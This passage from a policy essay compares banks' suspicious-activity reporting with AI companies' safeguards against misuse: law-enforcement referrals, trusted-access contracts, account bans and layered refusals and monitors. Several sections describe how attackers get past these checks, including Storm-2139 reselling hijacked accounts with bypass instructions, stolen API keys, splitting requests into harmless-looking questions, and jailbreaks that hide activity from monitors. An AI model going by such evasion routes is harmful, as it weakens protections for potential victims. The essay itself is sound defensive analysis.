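Excessive fines also weaken the bank's own checks, because a bank that will report a transaction whatever it finds has no reason to pay an analyst to look closely. If fines are too low, the bank reports nothing. Takáts recommends lowering excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $9,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $10,000 and return a bank facing the $1 million fine to the 10% threshold.

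### Does the model fit?

Takáts found that American banks filed more reports as penalties grew in the early 2000s, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Takáts's model predicts this pattern, but prosecutions may have fallen partly or entirely because many investigators moved to other work after the September 11 attacks.

Later accounts support the idea that banks file defensively. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by Adams & Reese, a law firm that advises banks, describes many reports as based on cash activity or on unusual but lawful conduct. They frequently left out information investigators needed, and some described activity too minor to require a report.

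The FBI's figures fit the model less well, but they are a poor test of it, because a larger database of reports names more people and so produces more links to investigations even if the added reports are worthless. If extra reports were overwhelming investigators, one might expect the share of active investigations linked to reports to fall. In the FBI's organised-crime drug programme, that share rose from 36.9% in fiscal 2023 to 47.6% in 2025, while in international terrorism it stayed near 15%. The 2023 figures come from regreport.info's *In '23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%*.

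The model works best for reports used as tips, where somebody has to choose which ones to pursue. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name, and millions of reports about other people don't get in the way. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, so searching is now a very common way to use the data. Software can also rank real reports to some degree, because they contain names, amounts and a written account. Flooding therefore mostly makes it harder to find criminals nobody suspected, which is also the main way an AI company's report could help.

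A better test would track what happened to individual reports, but the government has little of that information. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN limited data on how they used the reports, and that the Justice Department was falling short of its legal duty to provide such data.

### Costs and attempts to cut them

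Estimates of what banks spend on compliance depend heavily on who makes them and what they include. At the 11 banks GAO studied, the direct cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. It was around 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1% at the three largest. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reported spending about $2.4 billion a year. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated spending in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2023, but that covers every kind of financial-crime compliance.

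One survey found that banks and credit unions spend 21 hours on each SAR. If that is right, the 2.8 million SARs they filed in fiscal 2025 took about 59 million hours, or a year's work for more than 30,000 full-time staff.

The US government has begun trying to reduce low-value filings. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 isn't by itself a reason to file, and that they needn't document a decision not to report. Splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold was one of the suspicions in about 1.25 million suspicious activity reports that fiscal year, roughly a quarter of the total.

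A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would go further by changing what regulators punish. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* says that action over how a bank runs its program would generally focus on "significant or systemic" failures. In Takáts' terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single missed report, which should do more to reduce filing than telling banks they may file less. Forvis Mazars' count rose by 8% in 2025, but the October guidance covered less than three months of that year, so it is too early to see any effect.

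Cutting cash reports would be simpler, because they depend on a fixed threshold, which has been $10,000 since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) looks for ways to reduce the burden while keeping the useful information. Adjusting the threshold for inflation, to $72,880 in 2023, would have removed at least 90% of filings. The IRS defends the present threshold because nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000. A higher threshold might lose such reports, but the IRS figure doesn't show how many of those investigations needed them.

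### What OpenAI tells the police

AI companies have no general duty to report a customer who seems to be planning violence, an attack with a pathogen or a break-in at a hospital. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a voluntary policy of notifying law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user need not have named a target, a weapon and a date. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff read it in context.

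OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't break the figure down by country or type of threat, compare it with earlier quarters, or give the number of arrests. At that pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year from hundreds of millions of users, compared with nearly five million SARs from American financial firms. Police can read 800 reports, but the number doesn't show whether OpenAI has chosen the right ones.

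OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites two news stories. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies, which could make it hard for a court to judge what the conversation meant.

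OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including referral counts by country. Without knowing what police did with each referral, OpenAI will have the same difficulty as FinCEN in judging whether its threshold for referrals is right.

### The account banned before Tumbler Ridge

Under its earlier reporting threshold, OpenAI did not report a user who later committed a mass shooting. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police.

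O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but didn't find "credible and imminent planning". The law firm Edelson, a critic of the company, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but leadership decided against it. OpenAI had argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

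The monitor worked, and people reviewed what it found. The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, because an attack eight months away isn't imminent. If so, the fault was in the rule, which made OpenAI wait for evidence of when an attack would happen, something a user has no reason to reveal. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given police eight months to investigate.

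The shooter also evaded the ban with a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

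O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In the letter, O'Leary didn't mention reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review would be an easy way to find other cases those criteria missed, as long as the company still had the conversations.

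In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP. Under the bill, the guidelines would cover content giving "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, which is a much lower bar than an imminent and credible risk. But the bill's sections on chatbots contain no explicit duty to report.

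Under Canada's Bill C-34, chatbot companies would have to tell the commission how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. They would also have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill and direct them to a service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The Parliament of Canada (2026) still listed the bill at first reading in August.

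Pressure grew in September after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

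Even without a legal penalty, a company that fails to report a user who later kills someone can expect lawsuits and public anger. These work much like the fine in Takáts' model, so the company will be tempted to report more people on weaker evidence. Unlike banks, AI companies also risk bad publicity from needless reports, because a user visited by the police may find out why and tell a newspaper. That gives them a reason to be careful, as OpenAI's worry about distressed young people suggests.

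### Mandatory reports of child abuse

American law requires online services to report one kind of crime they discover. They must send apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 80 times the 947 it sent a year earlier. Producing these reports is much easier than judging a user's intent, because software can match an uploaded image against known illegal ones, and possessing such images is itself a crime.

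The volume of reports has already caused problems. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the centre had received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data gathered to train its models. Amazon didn't disclose where the images came from, so the centre could do nothing useful with its reports, and a few hundred reports that each named a user might have helped investigators more.

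Companies also want legal protection before doing more. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* supports a New York bill that would protect those who report and cooperate responsibly. It notes that testing a model with child sexual abuse material is illegal even when the material is simulated, which makes safeguards harder to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for the investigators who have to handle the companies' reports.

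### Incident reports are about the developer

State laws on frontier AI also require reports, but these mainly concern failures of a developer's models and security. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

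Using a model to lock one hospital's records would probably fall far below California's threshold. A customer who asked for help with a pathogen and was refused would cause no incident, although the police might need to hear about that person. Under the state laws, a government may learn that a safeguard has failed badly, but it doesn't receive a list of suspicious customers.

### Who would receive a report about a pathogen or an exploit

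A company that suspects a customer of planning a biological or cyber attack can report it to federal authorities. The FBI has a specialist in weapons of mass destruction in each field office, and federal guidance tells DNA synthesis companies to contact one about a suspicious order. For hacking, the FBI takes complaints online and the cybersecurity agency CISA accepts incident reports, though both systems mainly serve victims.

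None of these is an AI equivalent of FinCEN, which provides a standard form, a database that 464 agencies can search and a legal shield for the filer. An AI company reporting a suspected bioweapon project has no standard form and no duty to file. American privacy law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but how far that law covers chatbots is unsettled. This exception also fits an imminent attack better than a customer in the first month of a year-long project.

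Two features of the banks' system would help here without adding to the number of reports. American banks may share suspicions with one another under legal protection, and more than 7,200 institutions had registered to do so in fiscal 2025. If AI developers had the same protection, a developer that banned a customer could warn the others with less legal risk. FinCEN also asks banks whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In fiscal 2025, it asked about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. An AI company could answer similar requests about people the police already had good reason to suspect, and the base rate among them would be far higher than among its customers in general.

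If governments require AI companies to report suspected weapons work, the penalty for missing a case will largely determine which reports they receive. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, a company afraid of a large fine might forward all of its roughly 10,000 alarms, almost all of them false. A company whose reviewers first discarded the weak cases would forward only about 180, but it would miss nine more attackers. A law that punished only missed attackers would therefore favour the company that forwarded everything, even if nobody could read all the reports.

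## Contracts, account closure and penalties

An AI company that discovers misuse can use its contract with the customer to close the account and, in principle, claim damages, whether or not it calls the police. How well either threat deters misuse depends on what the customer has to lose.

### What an approved customer signs

Organisations that apply for Daybreak accept an addendum to their ordinary contract with OpenAI. It begins with a warranty, a binding promise that every answer on the application form is true. The customer must also tell OpenAI in writing when an answer stops being true. A false answer or an unreported change counts as a material breach, so OpenAI can remove a customer who lied without showing that they misused a model.

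Only the customer's own staff may use the looser access, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". The hospital's tester may therefore write an exploit for the hospital's server but may not use it against another hospital that hasn't agreed to a test.

The customer may not share its approved API keys and user IDs, or sell the abilities they unlock, without OpenAI's written consent. It must report suspected misuse immediately and is responsible for everything done under those credentials. Read literally, this includes what a thief does with a stolen key. The clause is harsh, but the key's owner is often better placed than OpenAI to notice unusual activity.

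OpenAI may suspend or end access to Daybreak at its sole discretion, without a refund. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business contract, a customer has 30 days to fix a material breach before OpenAI can terminate the contract. The addendum sets no such period for Daybreak.

Finally, the customer agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI owes to outsiders because someone used the credentials in breach of the addendum. The 2025 contract caps most claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but indemnities were already exempt from that cap. The addendum also removes the customer's cap on other claims, such as those for OpenAI's own losses. A testing firm that had paid $60,000 in fees could therefore owe OpenAI much more than that amount.

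The hospital is not a party to this contract. If a thief used the testing firm's key to lock the hospital's records, the hospital would have to sue under ordinary law, and the indemnity would only determine whether the firm had to reimburse OpenAI. Outsiders could get more help from a clause in the standard contract that lets OpenAI, after suspending or terminating a customer, share information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. The clause makes it harder for the customer to object to a warning, but it protects OpenAI less than the law protects a bank that files a suspicious activity report.

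A breach costs an established firm much more than it costs a criminal who applied through a shell company.

| Clause | Cost of a breach to an established testing firm | Cost to a criminal behind a shell company |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Loss of access its staff rely on | The effort of applying |
| Approved uses only | Loss of access and clients, and claims from victims | The account |
| No sharing or resale | Loss of access, and a claim with no cap | The account, minus what the resale earned |
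| Duty to report misuse | A claim for damage it could have limited | Nothing more, since the criminal is the one misusing it |
| Suspension at OpenAI's discretion | Interrupted work and no refund | The effort of getting another account |
| Indemnity | Possibly bankruptcy | A debt that an empty company never pays |

### Firms that serve clients

Security firms mostly work for other organisations, so a ban on sharing access must still let them serve clients. Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds of client work. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", clients use a defensive tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

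Each service or product needs its own approval, and a named company officer must sign off on it. For managed services, Anthropic's October rules also required the firm to confirm six security commitments. A firm that serves clients without approval breaks the program's terms and can lose its place.

OpenAI bars customers from giving outsiders access to Daybreak and sends firms that want to do this to a separate partner program. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that partners can build the model into their security services, but must keep direct access to themselves. This lets clients benefit from the model without being able to ask it for an exploit. Partners still have to check that clients own the systems they want tested.

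Anthropic enforces some of its rules with software. If an organisation exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose the looser settings until the number is back within the limit. The penalty is mild, but it applies every time, without the need for an investigation or lawsuit.

### When a penalty deters

Other clauses work only if customers fear the consequences of a breach. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, someone breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

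Suppose a criminal offers the testing firm $50,000 to use its key. The firm puts the chance of discovery at 10% and would lose $2 million in business and damages if caught. Its expected loss is $200,000, so it should refuse. Now suppose the approved customer is a shell company with $1,000 in the bank. If F is the penalty, A the assets anyone can seize and p the chance of being caught, the expected loss is p × min(F, A). For the shell company, this is at most $1,000 even if discovery is certain, so an uncapped indemnity deters it no more than a $2 million penalty would.

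An attacker with no money can still be sent to prison, but only if the police can identify and arrest them. Anonymity lowers the probability of punishment, p, and a foreign government's protection can bring it close to zero. Later penalties don't deter an attacker who expects to die.

Research on ordinary crime, reviewed by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in 2013, suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence does. If that holds for AI misuse, better monitoring would deter more people than harsher contract terms would.

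The uncapped indemnity may deter honest applicants but not criminals who sign for a company they plan to abandon. The owner of a two-person testing firm, for example, may decide not to apply because one stolen key could ruin the business.

### Eleven million bans

Closing accounts is by far the most common penalty. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times the 690,000 it banned in the same months of 2025. This doesn't mean that misuse grew at that rate, because the count covers accounts, and one reseller may run thousands of them. Anthropic's 2026 page also lists breaches of the terms of service and of its regional restrictions as grounds for a ban, while the 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy.

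The bans came to about 63,000 a day. If a person had spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would have needed more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, so software probably made most of these decisions.

Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true rate of wrongful bans could be higher than 0.4%, because an honest user may find it easier to open a new account than to appeal. It could approach 11% only if a great many wrongly banned users did not appeal.

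Neither figure measures how many banned users stopped, since an ordinary account is easy to replace. A Daybreak or Red Team Access customer would have to pass the review again to get a new account, so a ban is a real penalty for them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month, including some engaged in scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. Each case takes investigation, and companies often need one another's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Disrupting these networks makes criminal businesses more expensive to run, although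 a network that loses its accounts can move to another model.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft went further and sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme that abused AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes how some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and supplied access to customers, and the customers produced the forbidden content.

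The group collected customers' login details exposed in public sources, used them to get into the accounts, and altered what the AI services would do. It then resold the access with instructions for getting past the safeguards. Buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who hadn't consented. The method would work equally well for someone who wanted the AI to write a software exploit.

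The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

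Microsoft says the lawsuit had "a powerful deterrent impact". The messages show that the members were frightened, and fear of exposure may matter more to them than damages they would never pay. But a few weeks of quarrels online doesn't necessarily mean they stopped the business, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against someone in Iran. The business could also easily move to another provider. Microsoft says in its complaint that one defendant ran a version of the same software on Google's cloud, with what looked like stolen Google keys.

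Legal action hasn't ended the trade in access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers working openly on GitHub, Telegram and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and partly by selling users' prompts and answers as training data. After accusing three Chinese companies in February of copying Claude, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and governments, as Fortune (2026) reports. A developer acting alone can close a reseller's accounts but can't remove the advertisements or arrest the seller.

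### Cloud platforms and correspondent banks

Lawful intermediaries are easier to penalise because they have names, assets and a business to protect. Banking has long relied on this. A small bank in Estonia or Kenya usually has no branch in New York, so it opens an account with a large bank that does. The large bank, called the correspondent, makes dollar payments for the small bank's customers, although it has no direct dealings with them.

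FATF's rules require the correspondent bank to examine the small bank's business and its anti-money-laundering controls, but generally not to vet every one of the small bank's customers. The correspondent has to rely on what the small bank tells it, much as OpenAI relies on a warranty.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch shows what can go wrong. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of its non-resident customers, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. Much of the money was suspicious. American banks handled the dollar payments, and in December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to deceiving them about its customers and controls and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. Danske was identifiable and had the assets to pay, but the penalty came about seven years after the business had ended.

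A developer that sells through a cloud platform can see less of what its customers do than a correspondent bank, which sees the payments. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say that Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or answers on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, with an exception that apparently concerns its most capable models. Outside that exception, the cloud company has to notice misuse.

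Anthropic itself vets a cloud company's customers before they can join the Cyber Verification Program, which gives them less restricted access. This is more than FATF requires of a correspondent bank, and it is feasible because only a small share of the customers apply.

It is still hard to punish a careless intermediary without harming its honest customers. A correspondent bank that cuts off a small bank cuts off all that bank's customers, and an AI developer that suspends a coding app cuts off all the app's users. Under its standard contract, OpenAI can ask the business to suspend only the offending user, and can suspend that user directly if the business delays.

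### The fine for TD Bank

Banks also fear being penalized themselves. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. One regulator also barred the bank's American business from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets.

According to the Justice Department, TD Bank's automated system failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The system skipped domestic electronic transfers between accounts, as well as most cheques. Managers held down compliance spending while the bank's profits and risks grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts, and one of them gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

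FinCEN's share of the TD penalty was $1.3 billion. Sidley reports that FinCEN imposed just over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in all of fiscal 2025, which began nine days before the TD settlement, so nearly all of the year's total came from one bank. Such enforcement combines a very large penalty with a small chance of receiving it, which Nagin's review suggests is the less effective way to deter.

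TD was at fault for failing to monitor its transactions, which an inspector can prove from its software settings. Firms have less reason to report everyone if a regulator punishes them for failing to monitor rather than for each criminal they miss. The same approach would suit AI companies. A law could penalise a developer for leaving a sales channel unmonitored, but not for every attacker who gets past a reasonable monitor. However, TD's gaps lasted more than six years, so someone would have to inspect AI companies much sooner.

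### How much criminal money the system takes

The best-known estimates of how much criminal money anti-money-laundering controls recover are very low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol calculated that authorities in the European Union froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in a 2020 article that anti-money-laundering policy recovers less than 0.1% of criminal funds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

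All three estimates divide a poorly recorded number by a guess. Nobody can observe total criminal income, and the UN's range for it ran from 2.3% to 5.5% of world output. Europol counted all confiscation, including cash found in raids without a bank's help. Pol's cost comparison depends on industry surveys, some from firms that sell compliance software. Still, the conclusion holds even if the errors are large. If the UN had overestimated the laundered money tenfold, the seized share would still be only about 2%.

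Defenders of the system reply, more convincingly, that confiscation is only one of its aims. Bank records help to convict people of other crimes, as the tax investigators' figures suggest. To launder money, criminals also have to pay for shell companies, lawyers and people willing to lend their names, which makes some crimes not worth committing. A seizure rate measures neither benefit, but the defenders can't measure the deterrent effect either. The criminologists Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody can evaluate the system properly without better data.

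As an AI safeguard, penalties are useful only if they deter people beforehand, because an exploit or a protocol can't be confiscated after the fact. The banks' record provides little evidence of how often penalties deter people.

### Customers dropped to avoid the risk

There is better evidence of harm to honest customers. In "de-risking", a bank drops whole groups of customers it considers too risky, without judging each one. Suppose a firm that sends migrants' wages home earns its bank $20,000 a year, and the bank estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the account will lead to a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the bank closes the account even though it thinks the firm is almost certainly honest.

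In 2013, the year after HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures to prevent money laundering, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad send to their families. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. The fall was larger in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

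Banks drop customers because of low profits as well as fear of penalties. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor in these decisions. A small customer in a risky country may not bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of checking it. The two explanations overlap, because compliance costs reduce profits. The rules are also partly meant to make banks drop other banks with weak controls. But customers who lose a bank may turn to cash couriers, whom nobody monitors.

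### Whom AI companies leave out

AI companies face no penalty like TD's, but some of their rules have a similar effect. Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant sign-in. A bank with a large security department already has most of these, but two freelance testers who share an office would have to buy them, and would first need to form an organisation to be eligible.

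Whole countries are excluded too. The most extreme case was the June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. A company that can't tell which customers are forbidden, and faces a legal penalty for serving them, has to cut off all of them. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company hadn't received specific details of the security concern.

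Anthropic has chosen not to sell in China, which has pushed lawful users towards intermediaries, much as de-risking by banks pushes migrants towards couriers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes start-ups and other professionals turning to resellers, known as transfer stations, for a more stable connection. These customers pay for the proxy networks and supply the ordinary traffic in which a distiller or a hacker can hide. Selling to them directly would reduce that traffic, but it would also give official accounts to Chinese companies that want to copy the model, so Anthropic may reasonably prefer the grey market.

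So far, exclusion does less damage in AI than in banking. A person without a bank can't easily be paid, whereas a tester whom OpenAI rejects can still use its ordinary models or download an open one. The companies also earn money by admitting more customers, and with no large fines they have less reason to turn people away. Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest in constrained products in October, but it was accepting applications by December.

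## How the two kinds of safeguard work together

An attacker who gets past vetting still faces the model's refusals and classifiers, and one who finds a jailbreak can still lose the account. The combination gives less protection against attackers who can defeat both kinds of safeguard with the same skill or the same stolen key.

### Four attackers

A novice can open an ordinary account with an email address and a bank card, so the first real obstacle is the model's refusal. The refusal and the classifiers behind it are also the safeguards most likely to stop a novice. Someone with little training needs help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak has to keep working through many conversations, and each failed attempt may get the account flagged. The novice has the best chance of succeeding if someone more skilled publishes a universal jailbreak.

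A skilled criminal might instead steal a security firm's API key. Programs use these keys without anyone signing in, so the firm's hardware security keys don't help. If the developer accepts requests only from the firm's network addresses, the criminal must first get inside that network. Otherwise the first obstacles are the refusals and classifiers, which the developer has loosened as far as the firm's approval allows. The criminal also knows the work well enough to split it into ordinary programming questions. The attack will most likely end when the firm notices an unusual bill and cancels the key, or when the developer notices that the account is behaving differently. Some of the thieves in Anthropic's reports had access for weeks before that happened.

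A state-backed group with thousands of accounts first has to get past regional restrictions, which it does by buying access through resellers. It expects to lose accounts and replaces them. The model refuses the same requests on every account, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on the rest. The developer's best response is to find what the accounts have in common and ban them together, as Anthropic did with the espionage group that used Claude Code. That can end a campaign, but the group can start another or switch to a model it runs itself.

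An insider at a vetted firm has passed the identity check honestly, owns the right hardware key and works from an approved address. The developer has also loosened the refusals and classifiers for the approved firm. The remaining safeguards are the short list of requests that the developer blocks for everybody, the stored log, and colleagues who might notice. But the insider has a job to lose and is the only one of the four whose name the developer or employer probably knows, so the risk of discovery should deter the insider more than the others.

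| Attacker | First real obstacle | Most likely to stop them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary account | Trained refusal | Refusals and classifiers | A jailbreak somebody else has published |
| Skilled criminal, stolen key | Address allowlist, if there is one | Cancellation of the key | Harm done before anyone notices |
| State-backed group, thousands of accounts | Regional restrictions | Linking and banning the accounts, for a time | New accounts, or a model of its own |
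| Insider at a vetted firm | Blocks that apply to everyone | Review of the log, and fear of it | Requests that look like the firm's normal work |

### When the protections multiply

Suppose refusals and classifiers let through 5% of harmful attempts, and account-level safeguards miss 20%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attempts succeed (0.05 × 0.20). Adding the account-level safeguards therefore cuts successes by four-fifths.

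A developer that measures each safeguard separately and multiplies the average failure rates will underestimate the risk if the same people tend to defeat both. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from an expert. The refusals and classifiers let through 41% of experts' attempts and 1% of everyone else's, while the account-level safeguards miss 92% of experts' attempts and 12% of the rest. The average failure rates are 5% and 20%, which multiply to 1%, but 3.9% of all attempts succeed, nearly all of them by experts.

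The safeguards may also depend on the same software. Account monitoring often starts from a classifier's flags, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier can also keep reviewers from seeing the activity. Monitoring relies less on the classifier if it also uses evidence that a jailbreak doesn't change, such as the number of requests, the network address or a link to a banned account.

In other cases, each kind of safeguard makes the other more effective. An attacker whose jailbreak works 1.4% of the time needs about 50 independent attempts for an even chance of success. If the developer closes each account after three failures, the attacker has about a 4% chance of success per account and needs 17 accounts to make 50 attempts. Opening that many accounts is a small nuisance if each takes five minutes, but a serious obstacle if each requires a different person's passport.

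Clymer and colleagues combine the safeguards by adding up the delays they cause. Suppose a project needs r answers from a model, and a person can get Q answers a day when the model has no safeguards. The project takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The person is then no more likely to succeed in r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards than in r/Q days without them.

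For example, a project of 100 requests at five a day takes 20 days. If evading the refusals and classifiers adds half an hour per request, the project takes another six working days. If the developer also closes the account after every 20 requests, and getting a new one takes two days, five closures add ten more days. The project now takes 36 days, so anyone who gives up after a month fails.

In this method, a universal jailbreak removes the six days, and it also removes the ten days if it hides the requests from the monitor. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, which left time for repairs. They describe their risk model as a toy with very uncertain inputs. It covers only novices working on long projects, and they leave faster threats, which would include much hacking, as an open problem.

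### What a trusted account costs

Trusted-access programs relax model-level safeguards for users who have passed account-level checks. Suppose 2% of attackers obtain a trusted account by deceiving the reviewers, stealing a key or working for an approved firm. If the relaxed safeguards let through 80% of their attempts, this route contributes 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 98% of attackers still succeed 1% of the time, so the overall rate is 2.58%, more than two and a half times the 1% rate without the program.

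An 80% pass rate is plausible for some work, since Astra completed 92% of defenders' exploit tasks under Daybreak Blue in OpenAI's tests. The 1.6% figure is also based on the assumption that nobody catches a trusted attacker in time. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Ordinary accounts | Trusted accounts | Total success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted accounts | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
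| Starting example | 0.98% | 1.60% | 2.58% |
| Standard refusals and classifiers pass 1%, down from 5% | 0.20% | 1.60% | 1.80% |
| 0.5% of attackers get a trusted account | 1.00% | 0.40% | 1.40% |
| 10% of attackers get a trusted account | 0.90% | 8.00% | 8.90% |
| Relaxed safeguards pass 20% | 0.98% | 0.40% | 1.38% |
| Monitoring stops half of trusted attackers in time | 0.98% | 0.80% | 1.78% |

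Making the standard safeguards five times as hard to jailbreak lowers the total risk by less than a third, because attackers with trusted accounts don't face those safeguards. Making trusted accounts four times as hard to get lowers it by almost half. With these numbers, trusted accounts become the larger source of risk once more than about 1.2% of attackers have one.

These percentages are shares of attempts and don't reflect how much damage each one does. The attackers who get a trusted account will probably be among the most capable, so the added harm may be greater than the percentages suggest. The table also leaves out the benefit of defenders finding and fixing flaws they would otherwise have missed. A program that raises the success rate from 1% to 2.6% could still reduce total harm if it helps defenders enough.

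### Limiting what a trusted account can do

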